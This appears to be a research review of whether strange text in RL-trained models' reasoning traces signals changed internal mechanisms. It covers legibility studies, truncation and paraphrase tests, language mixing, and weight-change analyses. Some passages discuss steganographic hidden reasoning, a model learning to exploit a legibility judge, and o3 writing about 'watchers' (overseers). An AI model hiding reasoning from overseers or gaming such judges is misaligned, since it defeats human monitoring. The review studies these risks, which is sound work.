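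Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *BroRL* that ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps and then got worse. They got it to improve again by sampling 512 outputs per question instead of 16. The 3,000 steps are presumably counted differently from the hundreds of thousands mentioned in *Scaling Up RL*.

The switch from 16 to 512 outputs would be a good test of whether filler spreads by chance. With 32 times as many outputs, the random part of training's effect on a useless word's probability shrinks by a factor of about 5.7, the square root of 32. Filler that spreads by chance should then spread more slowly, even as accuracy improves, while a word that helps should keep spreading. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a science and mathematics model that was also trained with larger groups of outputs after a prolonged stage, so the same comparison would work there.

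### Does drift depend on the task being new?

The SPAR models could already solve most of the GSM8K problems they were trained on. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that drift arises mainly on tasks that are new to the model. Training on a familiar task only needs to make existing solutions more common, but on a new task the model has to learn new behavior, which can include new uses of language when nothing rewards normal wording.

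They trained three small base models on GSM8K, either with reinforcement learning or with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and repeated each combination with five random seeds. To measure legibility, they cut each trace off at ten points and showed the fragments, without the question, to three other small models. A trace counted as legible if these models were good at guessing the trained model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

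| Base model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Legibility difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

A negative difference means that reinforcement learning left the traces harder to follow than fine-tuning did. The accuracy before training counts a question as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the base models often answered correctly and then went on to write new questions. Much of Qwen's training therefore consisted of learning to stop after answering. Its traces were as legible as the fine-tuned ones. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and their traces were less legible than the fine-tuned ones. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave nearly the same differences.

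This is the best evidence so far that strange text might accompany new abilities. If it holds up, it would support treating text drift as a sign of changed mechanisms, since training that teaches a new ability seems more likely to need new ones. But the task was familiar to only one of the three models, and that model differs from the other two in additional ways.

GSM8K may also not have been very new to Llama. If a model solves each question 8% of the time, a group of sixteen outputs has a 74% chance of containing a right answer, so reinforcement learning could raise accuracy a lot only by making existing solutions more common. The measure is also imperfect because a muddled argument is hard to complete even in plain English. This could affect Gemma's results, since it still got 88% of the questions wrong after reinforcement learning. Comparing models with similar accuracy helps, but fine-tuned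 models also copy the tidy layout of the worked solutions, which makes their next step easier to guess.

One Llama trace gives the cost of a dog where it should give the cost of grooming the dog. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, although it could be an ordinary mistake by a weak model. They acknowledge that none of their models produced text as unreadable as the strangest traces from leading models.

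They also had models from different seeds read each other's traces. Llama and Gemma models did this less well after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning, which suggests that each run's text had drifted differently. The SPAR runs shared some of their odd tokens across seeds, but those tokens came from high-temperature sampling and seemed to carry no meaning, so the two findings are compatible.

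### What readable reasoning costs

Training a model to keep its reasoning readable may reduce its accuracy. DeepSeek-AI found a slight loss with R1's language-consistency reward, and Schoen cites OpenAI's 2024 research on prover-verifier games as another reason to expect one. In these games, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compares 12 models by how useful their traces are to weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate at 81% but ranked eleventh in usefulness, while QwQ ranked high with an accuracy of 51%. This trade-off is between finished models that differ in many ways, so it doesn't measure what any one of them would lose if it were trained for legibility. A strong model may also write readable English but skip steps that a weaker model needs. QwQ was among the models with illegible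 traces in Jose's study, so a model's ranking can depend heavily on how legibility is defined.

In the same comparison, reward models' scores barely reflected this kind of legibility. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between the scores and the usefulness of a trace was about −0.08. Training a model to maximize such scores would therefore do little to keep its reasoning easy for weaker models to follow.

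Sullivan and Koller make the stronger claim that any limit on drift must also limit the reward a model can reach. Their theorem is correct under their definition of drift, which is the KL divergence from human writing to the model's output. That direction penalizes a model for giving low probability to anything people write, including mistakes.

Suppose people get a problem wrong 10% of the time. A model that never writes a wrong solution, but writes each correct one in the same proportion as people do, is infinitely far from human language by this definition. The distance in the other direction, from model to human, is only 0.11 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better answers require stranger words.

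Sullivan and Koller recognize that the divergence can come from the answers alone. They reply that on problems people usually fail, a humanlike trace would normally contain wrong reasoning, so if the right answer followed it, the words in the trace would no longer have their usual meaning. But a model could also learn to write the correct humanlike traces that people rarely produce. Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested the theorem in training.

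Training a model against a legibility judge may reduce its accuracy, and it may also teach the model to exploit the judge. The SPAR team refers to an earlier attempt in which the model easily learned to do this. A high score from a judge used in training may therefore be weak evidence that a person can follow the trace.

### How far the small experiments reach

The high-temperature and KL experiments show that a training setting can make text strange without teaching a model anything obviously new. Someone reading only the traces would have seen a warning, even though the model was still doing grade-school arithmetic in much the same way. The sampling temperature, KL coefficient and length rules would have explained most of the strangeness. Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that drift can also accompany learning, so these experiments don't show that strange text is always a false alarm.

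The small scale of these experiments is a serious limitation. The SPAR team's run on 64,000 Big-Math problems, at the usual five outputs each, would have used about 320,000 traces, or 6% of the number in R1-Zero's training. R1-Zero also has more than 400 times as many parameters, and its training wasn't confined to an adapter. A larger model might be able to use odd text in ways that a small one can't.

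The SPAR team thinks that meaningless words could become useful in longer runs, and a commenter under the post expects this to happen by default. Once such words are common in a model's traces, occasionally putting them to use should earn at least as much reward as never doing so. The commenter predicts that experiments will appear to contradict one another. In some, the meaningless words will do nothing. In others, the model will use them, but ordinary words would work just as well. In still others, removing them will lower accuracy. These results could all come from different stages of the same process. To test this, researchers would have to save checkpoints throughout a long run and remove the same meaningless words from the traces at each one.

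## Experiments that remove or change the odd text

Researchers can test whether a model used the odd text in its trace by removing or changing that text and checking whether the answers get worse. This test is more direct than reading the trace, which can't show whether the model used the words. Text is load-bearing if removing it lowers accuracy because the model was using its content.

A base model has no obvious use for the word "marinade" in a chemistry problem. If a trained model needs the word there, training has given the network a way of using text that it didn't get from pretraining. If the model does just as well without it, the word is a by-product of training, and its spread is little evidence of how the model reasons. Language mixing is harder to interpret, because a model could need the mixed text and still rely only on pretrained abilities.

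### Cutting QwQ's traces short

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, the study that gave R1 its disputed illegibility scores, Arun Jose tested how Alibaba's QwQ answers when its reasoning is cut off before it becomes illegible. Jose split each trace into chunks of 5,000 characters, usually five to ten per trace, and had the judge model score each chunk. Jose then cut each trace at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, gave the earlier part to another copy of QwQ, and closed the reasoning section so that the copy had to answer immediately. Wrong answers increased by 36%.

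If that is a relative increase, the loss of accuracy depends on how often QwQ was wrong to begin with. If its error rate rose from 40% to 54%, it would lose about a quarter of its right answers. If the rate rose from 60% to 82%, it would lose more than half. A much larger percentage for lost accuracy could therefore describe the same result.

Jose concluded that the illegible text was useful to QwQ. But the cut also removes any later readable reasoning. A commenter pointed out that a trace could contain a few meaningless words and then the sensible step that solves the problem. Cutting at the first meaningless word would then lower accuracy even if those words had no effect.

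Jose repeated the experiment with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. This makes it less likely that the drop came from removing readable text inside the first bad chunk, but it could still have come from removing readable text after that chunk. The cut may even come earlier and remove more text, because ten times as many chunks could trigger it.

A useful control would cut readable traces at the same points. If accuracy fell as much, the result would show only that unfinished reasoning leads to worse answers. Jose's post doesn't report this comparison. Letting the model continue reasoning after the cut wouldn't solve this problem, because QwQ often replaced the removed text with at least as much new reasoning.

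A trace that stops abruptly is also unfamiliar input for the model. Jose doubted that stopping in mid-sentence mattered much, since the trace had few well-defined sentences by that point. But small changes in format can matter. In exploratory work for Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, asking a model to break its thoughts into blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 7%. Unfamiliarity could explain part of Jose's result, but the missing later reasoning seems the more serious problem.

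### Are illegible traces more often right?

If QwQ had developed a better language for reasoning, its less legible attempts at a question should succeed more often. For each question, Jose sampled 100 answers and computed the correlation between legibility and correctness. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and averaged 0.061.

A correlation of that size accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in correctness. The differences between questions may be noise, because correlations of about 0.1 in either direction often occur by chance with 100 samples. Jose took the result as evidence against complex steganography, in which a model hides efficient reasoning in text that people can't read.

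The result compares illegible attempts with readable ones, not with shorter traces that leave the illegible text out, so it doesn't show that the text is useless. In the comments on *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist offers a hunch that stopping R1 where the faulty host's gibberish began would have done little harm.

Length complicates all of these comparisons, since traces tend to become less legible as they go on. lbernick, who had found the judge scores unreliable, describes a different method in a comment under *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. lbernick gave QwQ complete traces, sampled several answers from each, and compared their accuracy with QwQ's usual accuracy on the question.

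The more illegible traces led to more right answers, but the effect disappeared when lbernick controlled for length. Longer traces apparently helped, and they were also less legible. lbernick never wrote up the experiment in full because of doubts about the scores, so the result is preliminary. Still, neither experiment gives much reason to think that illegible text works better for QwQ than readable text of the same length.

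### Deleting the odd words and retraining

An experimenter could delete only the nonsense words instead of cutting the whole trace. The commenter who objected to Jose's cuts expected this to reduce accuracy only a little.

Jose agreed that some of the words were probably useless but doubted that anyone could reliably pick them out. When Jose asked a Claude model to explain one illegible passage, it only reported being confused. In o3's "Provide disclaim disclaim watchers", the word that matters is "watchers", which o3 uses to mean overseers. An editor who hadn't seen that usage could easily delete the word, because it looks as meaningless as the others.

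Even a perfect edit would leave the model with an unfamiliar kind of trace. Caleb Biddulph proposes fine-tuning the model on its edited traces to solve this. If accuracy stayed low after the fine-tuning, the model probably needed the deleted words.

Another commenter gave a 90% chance that the models in Jose's study would lose no more than 3% of their performance in such a test, and guessed that careful editing could reduce the loss to below 1%. The commenter thought that text that only keeps the input familiar shouldn't count as useful. Jose expected models with traces at least as illegible as o3's to lose more than 3%, but less than they would from cutting the trace.

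Jose wanted to run the test but never did, and nobody seems to have published a result for illegible traces. The test would need many samples because Jose's question set, GPQA Diamond, has only 198 questions. If two equally good models each answered every question once and got about half right, their scores would typically differ by up to 5 percentage points by chance. Collecting about twenty answers per question would reduce that chance difference to roughly 1 point, which is small enough to detect a loss of 3 points.

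The closest experiment used readable traces. Anthropic took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early checkpoint of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another Claude model paraphrase them. It then fine-tuned one copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very similar accuracy on 1,500 problems. Paraphrasing should have disrupted any code hidden in the original wording, so the checkpoint probably did not depend on one for mathematics.

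This design is especially relevant to mechanism because it fine-tunes the base model. If a base model learns to solve problems as well from the edited traces as from the originals, it doesn't need any special ability to read the removed wording. Biddulph's version starts from the trained model, which might have such an ability and learn to do without it. However, traces written with the help of a hidden code could still be good training examples after paraphrasing.

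Anthropic also tried a cruder edit, deleting words at random from the traces used to train a smaller base model. Deleting 5% of the words slightly reduced the model's performance, and deleting 20% reduced it much more. The drops in performance were about the same for original and paraphrased traces. These results show that badly damaged text is hard for a base model to imitate, which could also affect a test on o3's traces if the editor removed too much.

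Which words are removed seems to matter more than how many. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) reports that greedy pruning can delete 30% of a trace and leave its key steps, intermediate quantities and answer intact. Most of the damage was to punctuation and small function words. These findings come from ratings of the edited text, not from the accuracy of a model trained on it, but the paper describes the traces as suitable for training.

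Anthropic also tested whether extra text could help merely by giving the network more forward passes. It trained one model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering and another with no reasoning, and both performed poorly. Filler did not replace reasoning in this experiment, although long reinforcement learning might teach a model to use filler better than this fine-tuning did.

The missing test would take little effort to run on the small models in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*. Their nonsense tokens stand out from the arithmetic, so deciding what to delete should be much easier than with o3.

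### Where QwQ's mixed languages came from

The most extensive intervention on odd text concerns language mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, first tried to find which stage of training causes it. They gave models MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in both English and Chinese, and counted switches between the languages after removing formulas. With Chinese prompts, the Qwen models gave these results:

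| Model | Training | Problems with mixing | Tokens between switches | Text in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining only | 14.8% | 668 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Adds fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Adds outcome-based reinforcement learning | 77.4% | 217 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Later version of QwQ | 29.2% | 586 | 0.48% |

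In each of these models, fewer than 1% of problems led to mixing when the prompts were in English. Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on correctness triggers mixing after the preceding stage has suppressed it.

QwQ-32B-Preview fits this well, but the later QwQ looks much more like the base model. It switched languages on more problems, partly because its traces were more than three times as long. The number of tokens between switches was fairly similar, and a smaller share of its text was in the other language. For this model, reinforcement learning may mostly have restored a behavior from pretraining.

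The DeepSeek models fit less well. R1-Zero mixed languages on 10.9% of the Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%, although only R1 was trained with a reward for consistent language. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling could be responsible, since they always took the most probable token. They also ran the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, the service behind the hosting problem in Jose's study. Language mixing also appeared on more than 20% of problems in two models that DeepSeek-AI had only fine-tuned on R1's outputs, so imitation can produce it too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning.

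Checkpoints from one training run, Tina-Open-RS1, give more direct evidence. The run used GRPO and an adapter to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from R1's outputs. Li and colleagues found mixing in 25% of responses to English problems at the start, 66% at step 400, 86% at step 1,200 and 100% from step 1,800.

Early in the run, mixed responses also scored higher than others in the same group, for example 0.44 against 0.28 before training. GRPO would therefore make mixing more common whether mixing helped the model or merely tended to occur in good responses. The percentages are all whole multiples of 1/64, so there may have been as few as 64 responses per checkpoint, which would make the initial difference in scores only about one standard error. At step 1,200, the few responses in one language scored higher than the mixed ones (0.61 against 0.56).

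### Forcing the model to use one language

Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking every token from the unwanted language at each step. When the model had to answer Chinese questions only in Chinese, its accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points from about 90.6%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

Li and colleagues found the opposite on Gaokao Cloze, a set of 118 fill-in-the-blank mathematics questions from China's college entrance examination, where the model did better when it could use only Chinese. They suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on these questions, which it probably saw mostly in Chinese during pretraining, but still tends to switch to English.

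Blocking tokens has the same weakness as cutting or editing a trace. QwQ-32B-Preview often wrote "wait a minute" or "Final Answer" in English within Chinese reasoning. When it was about to write one of these, the block forced it to use wording it would rarely have chosen, which could lower accuracy even if English had no advantage. Li and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. The loss on MATH500 is also similar in size to the 7% loss that Anthropic saw from a change of format. But the model improved on Gaokao despite the block, which makes it harder to attribute everything to the block.

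Many of the language switches look useful for ordinary reasons. The English word "undefined" takes one token, while two possible Chinese equivalents take two each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English for technical terms such as "Pythagorean identity". When it was stuck, it sometimes changed language altogether, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

These examples weaken the case that odd text the model relies on is a sign of new mechanisms. A model that writes "undefined" because the word is short and precise is using vocabulary from pretraining. To test this, one could give the mixed trace to the base model and see whether the English words help it as much as they help the trained model. If they do, reinforcement learning changed which words the model writes but did not need to create a new way of reading them.

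### Predicting which switches help

Li and colleagues also looked for information inside the network about when switching languages would be useful. They took points in QwQ-32B-Preview's traces and completed each trace from there with and without a switch. Some switches occurred naturally, and the researchers forced others where the model's choice of language was uncertain. They counted a switch as beneficial if it turned a wrong answer into a right one, and harmful if it did the reverse.

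Of 2,670 language switches on Gaokao problems, 76% did not affect whether the answer was right, 14% helped and 10% hurt. Changing any word partway through a trace can change the rest of it, so replacing a word with a synonym in the same language might also have changed some answers. Without that comparison, we can't say how many of the effects came from the change of language.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe on activity from five of the network's layers, the direction of the switch, whether the switch was natural, and how uncertain the model was about the language. During generation, they blocked switches the probe predicted would hurt and forced ones it predicted would help. Averaged over five random splits of the problems, accuracy rose by 1.62 percentage points on MATH500 and 2.92 on Gaokao Cloze.

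Each Gaokao test set contained about 24 of the 118 problems, so the gain there is less than one extra problem per test. The probe's score for helpful minus harmful decisions on Gaokao also averaged almost exactly zero. The gains are suggestive, but they only weakly support the claim by Li and colleagues that the model mixes languages as a deliberate strategy. They also don't show whether reinforcement learning created the information the probe used, because Li and colleagues didn't train a similar probe on the base model.

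### o3's odd words in a prompt

Outsiders can't edit o3's reasoning while it runs, but they can put its odd words in a prompt. A LessWrong user asked o3 for a new kind of sudoku and inserted strings such as "marinade disclaim illusions" into the request. The visible reasoning didn't mention them. When the user inserted "glitch quantum glitch syntax" instead, o3 remarked on the words and treated them as a stylistic choice. The user guessed that o3's odd words are meaningless padding that pushes the network's internal activity in some simple direction.

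Another user tried the "glitch" prompt and got only a passing reference to a "more glitchy feel". Near-synonyms of the odd words, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions", also produced one brief, inaccurate comment. A glitch-themed sudoku is easier to imagine than a disclaim-themed one, so o3 may have reacted to the theme. Users see only a summary of o3's reasoning, which could have left out a remark about the odd words. Nobody reported running the prompts enough times to tell a real difference from chance.

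Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, because a model can learn to use a word in its own reasoning but ignore it in a user's message, much as it learns to ignore stray links and formatting in web pages. If o3 ignores "marinade" in a prompt, it might still use the word when it appears in a reasoning trace.

The word counts also fit poorly with pure padding. In one set of o3's traces, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" came in the same phrase, "they parted disclaim marinade". The user who proposed the padding explanation saw this as evidence against it, though a fixed phrase might still be a meaningless habit. A more direct test would be to make these words less probable throughout o3's reasoning and measure its accuracy, but OpenAI doesn't let users adjust word probabilities for its reasoning models.

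## What reinforcement learning changes in weights and activations

When a model's weights are public, researchers can check for internal change by comparing the trained model with its base model, instead of inferring change from unreadable text. They can sample many outputs from both models, subtract one set of weights from the other, or compare activations, the numbers each network computes as it processes text. Most groups that have made such comparisons conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to use abilities it already had. If they are right, the pretrained mechanisms mostly survive, and strange text usually won't mean that they have changed.

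### Solving problems in many attempts

The best-known evidence is the finding by Yue and colleagues that base models overtake trained ones when both get enough attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, then tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones:

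| Training step | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450, the model was nearly three times as likely as the base model to solve a new problem on its first attempt. But with 256 attempts at each of the 821 new problems, it solved about 43 fewer than the base model did. After step 150, its first-attempt success rate rose by 16 percentage points on the training problems and only 3 on the new ones, so much of the later training apparently taught it to solve the training problems specifically.

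On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23, and a version trained by another group solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful traces for the hardest problems, which a model solved in under 5% of attempts. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for five of six such problems, and the trained model for four of six.

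One base-model solution printed as correct suggests that these successes can be fragile. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. After two failed calculations, the model sets up the right equation. It then adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model reaches the correct answer, 73, with a valid method but partly by luck.

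Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how probable the trained model's traces are under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a low value means that the model assigns the text high probability. The trained model's traces had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own traces, so by this measure they were the kind of text the base model tends to write.

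The test covered only two AIME problems, with sixteen traces per model for each. Averaging can also hide a few very unlikely words. If the base model gives one token in a 1,000-token trace a probability of one in a million, that token contributes 13.8 nats but raises the trace's perplexity by only about 1.4%. Perplexity would therefore barely change if a trace contained an occasional "marinade" or a few unlikely words that decide whether the answer is right.

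### Borrowing a few tokens from the trained model

A few such words seem to account for most of the gain in accuracy. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems. They then ran the base model and the trained model's step-460 checkpoint side by side on the same growing trace. They sampled the next token from the base model when both models ranked the same token highest, and used the trained model's top token when the two differed.

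The results on 120 AIME problems, along with two variations that borrow less from the trained model, were:

| Method | Solved on first attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own favorite token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Trained model's favorite token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
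| Trained model | 19.3% |

Taking 4% of the tokens from the trained model and the rest from the base model recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%). On MATH500, this recovered the entire gain for this model, and the published scores imply 87 to 89% for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. In a response of about 6,200 tokens, 4% is roughly 250 tokens, and each one can affect what the base model generates afterward because it stays in the context. The base model alone wrote responses about half as long.

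The word "Alright" is a small example of text drift. The trained model consistently opens with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model opens differently almost every time. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" gave it 35% of the gain from training, presumably because it had learned from its pretraining data that careful work tends to follow such an opening. A word can therefore become common during reinforcement learning, and even improve accuracy, without any new mechanism for reading it.

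The trained model also writes "wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Inserting such words by fixed rules did not give the same benefit as the later borrowed tokens, so timing seems to matter.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning merely makes the base model's most probable traces more likely. They sampled from the base model, without further training, using a method that raises each trace's probability to the fourth power and so strongly favors probable traces. This added 2.4 points on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. On hard problems, at least under these settings, reinforcement learning did more than make the base model's most probable traces more likely.

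The small number of borrowed tokens also doesn't show that the mechanism is unchanged. The trained network reads the whole trace and computes its preferred token at every step, so if training had given it a new circuit for planning, it would act through exactly these 250 choices. Similarly, a weak chess player who borrows a grandmaster's move whenever the two disagree will play well, but we learn little from this about how the grandmaster finds the moves.

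### Counting the weights that changed

Comparing weights avoids this problem because it directly examines the network. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or training on human preferences. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

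Two of the training runs were then repeated with the previously unchanged weights frozen. The new models performed at least as well as the originals and had nearly identical weights. Rounding accounts for much of the impression that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of the network.

Most of these models store weights in bfloat16, which has about two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than half that when the software saves the weight. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise format. The models performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. The original count therefore includes only weights that moved by more than roughly 0.2 to 0.4% of their size.

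Mukherjee and colleagues also counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For a weight of 0.0001, that hides a change of up to 10%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted with a tolerance that scales with the size of the weight:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 2.8% |
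| The resulting distilled model | GRPO on mathematics or code | 45.5–53.8% |
| The same distilled model | ProRL, over 3,000 steps | 36.3–38.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79.7–79.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO on mathematics | 91.7% |

Fine-tuning on another model's outputs had changed 97% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights before its reinforcement learning began. Comparing such a model with its original base model would mostly show changes from the fine-tuning.

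The difference may have more to do with who wrote the training text than with the reward. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 91% of a model's weights stayed the same when they fine-tuned it on its own correct outputs, but only about 7% did in preference training on text the model would have been unlikely to write. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping from a GRPO run barely changed the share of unchanged weights (68.8%, against 69.8% with them).

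The longest runs in the recount changed the most weights, which matters for predictions about heavily trained models. Mukherjee and colleagues followed one run in which the share of unchanged weights fell gradually and seemed to settle near 80%. They also point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which 86% of weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps. They acknowledge that all of these models, including R1-Zero, might be severely undertrained, but think this is less likely. A 2026 study by Wang and colleagues found that weights and outputs drift almost linearly during training, which gives some reason to doubt that the change levels off.

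R1-Zero is also the only model here that has a public base model and is known for mixing languages in its traces. Training left 86% of its weights unchanged, which is well within the range of the study's other models. The comparison is rough because larger models tend to keep more of their weights unchanged, but it gives no sign that R1-Zero's strange text came with unusually large changes in its weights.

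### Where the changes fall

A count of changed weights doesn't show whether the changes affect the parts of the network that matter most. Zhu and colleagues examined this with singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into a set of directions and measures how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs along each one. The few most amplified directions, called the principal directions, account for much of what the matrix does.

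Reinforcement learning left the strengths nearly unchanged and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while supervised fine-tuning changed both considerably more. This result held for a long training run on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, for Qwen3-14B models with matched mathematics performance, and for models trained to search the web or use tools.

Zhu and colleagues explain this partly by the small size of each update and partly by the structure of the pretrained weights. To test the second explanation, they scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base with rotations and permutations designed to leave its outputs unchanged. Normally, two training runs from the same model change many of the same weights. In the scrambled layers, the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance, but it stayed high in the other layers. The arrangement of the pretrained weights therefore seems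 to determine where reinforcement learning changes them.

In another experiment, they froze the large weights that contribute most to the principal directions and trained the remaining 70% or so. Training closely followed a normal run and reached similar accuracy. This is good evidence that the strongest pretrained pathways don't need to change much for a model to improve at mathematics.

Small weight changes can still add something new if their effects add up. Suppose a unit in a network sums 4,096 inputs, each about 1 in size, using weights of about 0.02 with random signs. Its output is typically about 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28. Suppose every weight then shifts by 0.00012, with signs chosen to match one particular pattern of inputs. For that pattern, the output changes by 4,096 × 0.00012, or about 0.5, which is nearly 40% of its typical size. Each weight has changed by only about 0.6%, and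 for unrelated inputs the shifts mostly cancel. The unit now responds to a new pattern, but measuring the principal directions would hardly reveal the change.

Work on low-rank adapters suggests that low-rank weight changes can be enough to improve reasoning. Ward and colleagues (2025) recovered 73 to 90% of a reasoning model's performance with adapters that change each weight matrix along a single direction. Mukherjee and colleagues found that full training changes each matrix along almost every available direction, but they count even directions with tiny changes. The two findings are compatible because most of those changes may have very little effect.

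Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well the size of an internal change predicts a loss of earlier abilities. They trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about recognizing clothes. Three measures of weight change explained 34 to 58% of the variation in forgetting, and two measures of activation change explained 52 to 55%. KL divergence between the outputs before and after training explained 93 or 96%, depending on its direction. In language models, the best fit explained 71%. Here, the change in outputs predicted forgetting better than simple measurements inside the network did. Forgetting is one of the consequences people worry about when a mechanism changes, but it isn't the same as a change in mechanism.

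### Steering a base model into reasoning

A more demanding test is to rebuild the trained model's abilities from parts that the base model already has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, did this for nine pairs of base and trained models, steering each base model towards the behavior of its trained counterpart:

1. Collect traces from the trained model and average its activations over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe activations using a short list of features, sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 categories. These correspond to steps such as checking a result or backtracking.
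2. Feed the trained model's traces to the base model and find the places where the two models predict different next tokens. For each category, learn a vector that makes the trained model's token more likely when added to the base model's activations. A small additional network learns how strongly to add it.
3. Let the base model write a new solution while the trained model reads along. Where their predictions differ, use the autoencoder to identify the category in the trained model's activations, and add the matching vector to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through the network.

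Four of the trained models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which had only reinforcement learning. Four others are DeepSeek's distilled models, which had only supervised fine-tuning on R1's outputs. QwQ had both. On MATH500, six of the pairs gave these results:

| Trained model | Base accuracy | Steered base accuracy | Trained accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
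| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

The steered models recovered about 76% of the gap for the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for the distilled models, but their published scores average about 8% for the four distilled pairs and 11% only if QwQ is included.

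They attribute the difference to the source of the training text. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that a model already produces, so the trained model's reasoning steps have counterparts in the base model. Distillation trains a model to imitate a teacher, which may use reasoning methods that the base model lacks. Steering recovered more for the larger distilled models, perhaps because larger base models already have more of the teacher's methods.

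For the 32-billion-parameter models, both kinds of training left a gap of about 35 points on MATH500, so a larger improvement doesn't explain why the distilled model was harder to match. But imitating R1 may have changed the model's style in ways that a handful of vectors can't reproduce. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the low recovery could come from limits in how they learned the vectors.

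The choice of vectors matters. In tests on two Open-Reasoner-Zero models, replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Choosing a random category each time lowered recovery from about 77% to between 20 and 28%. The software steered only 5 to 12% of tokens for this family, using a set of at most 15 vectors, so the vectors can't simply contain the answers.

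The results support the view that many pretrained abilities survive, but for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero models, steering left 40 to 51% of the gap on the two harder sets of problems. The reconstruction was therefore incomplete for those models, and more so than for the two smaller ones.

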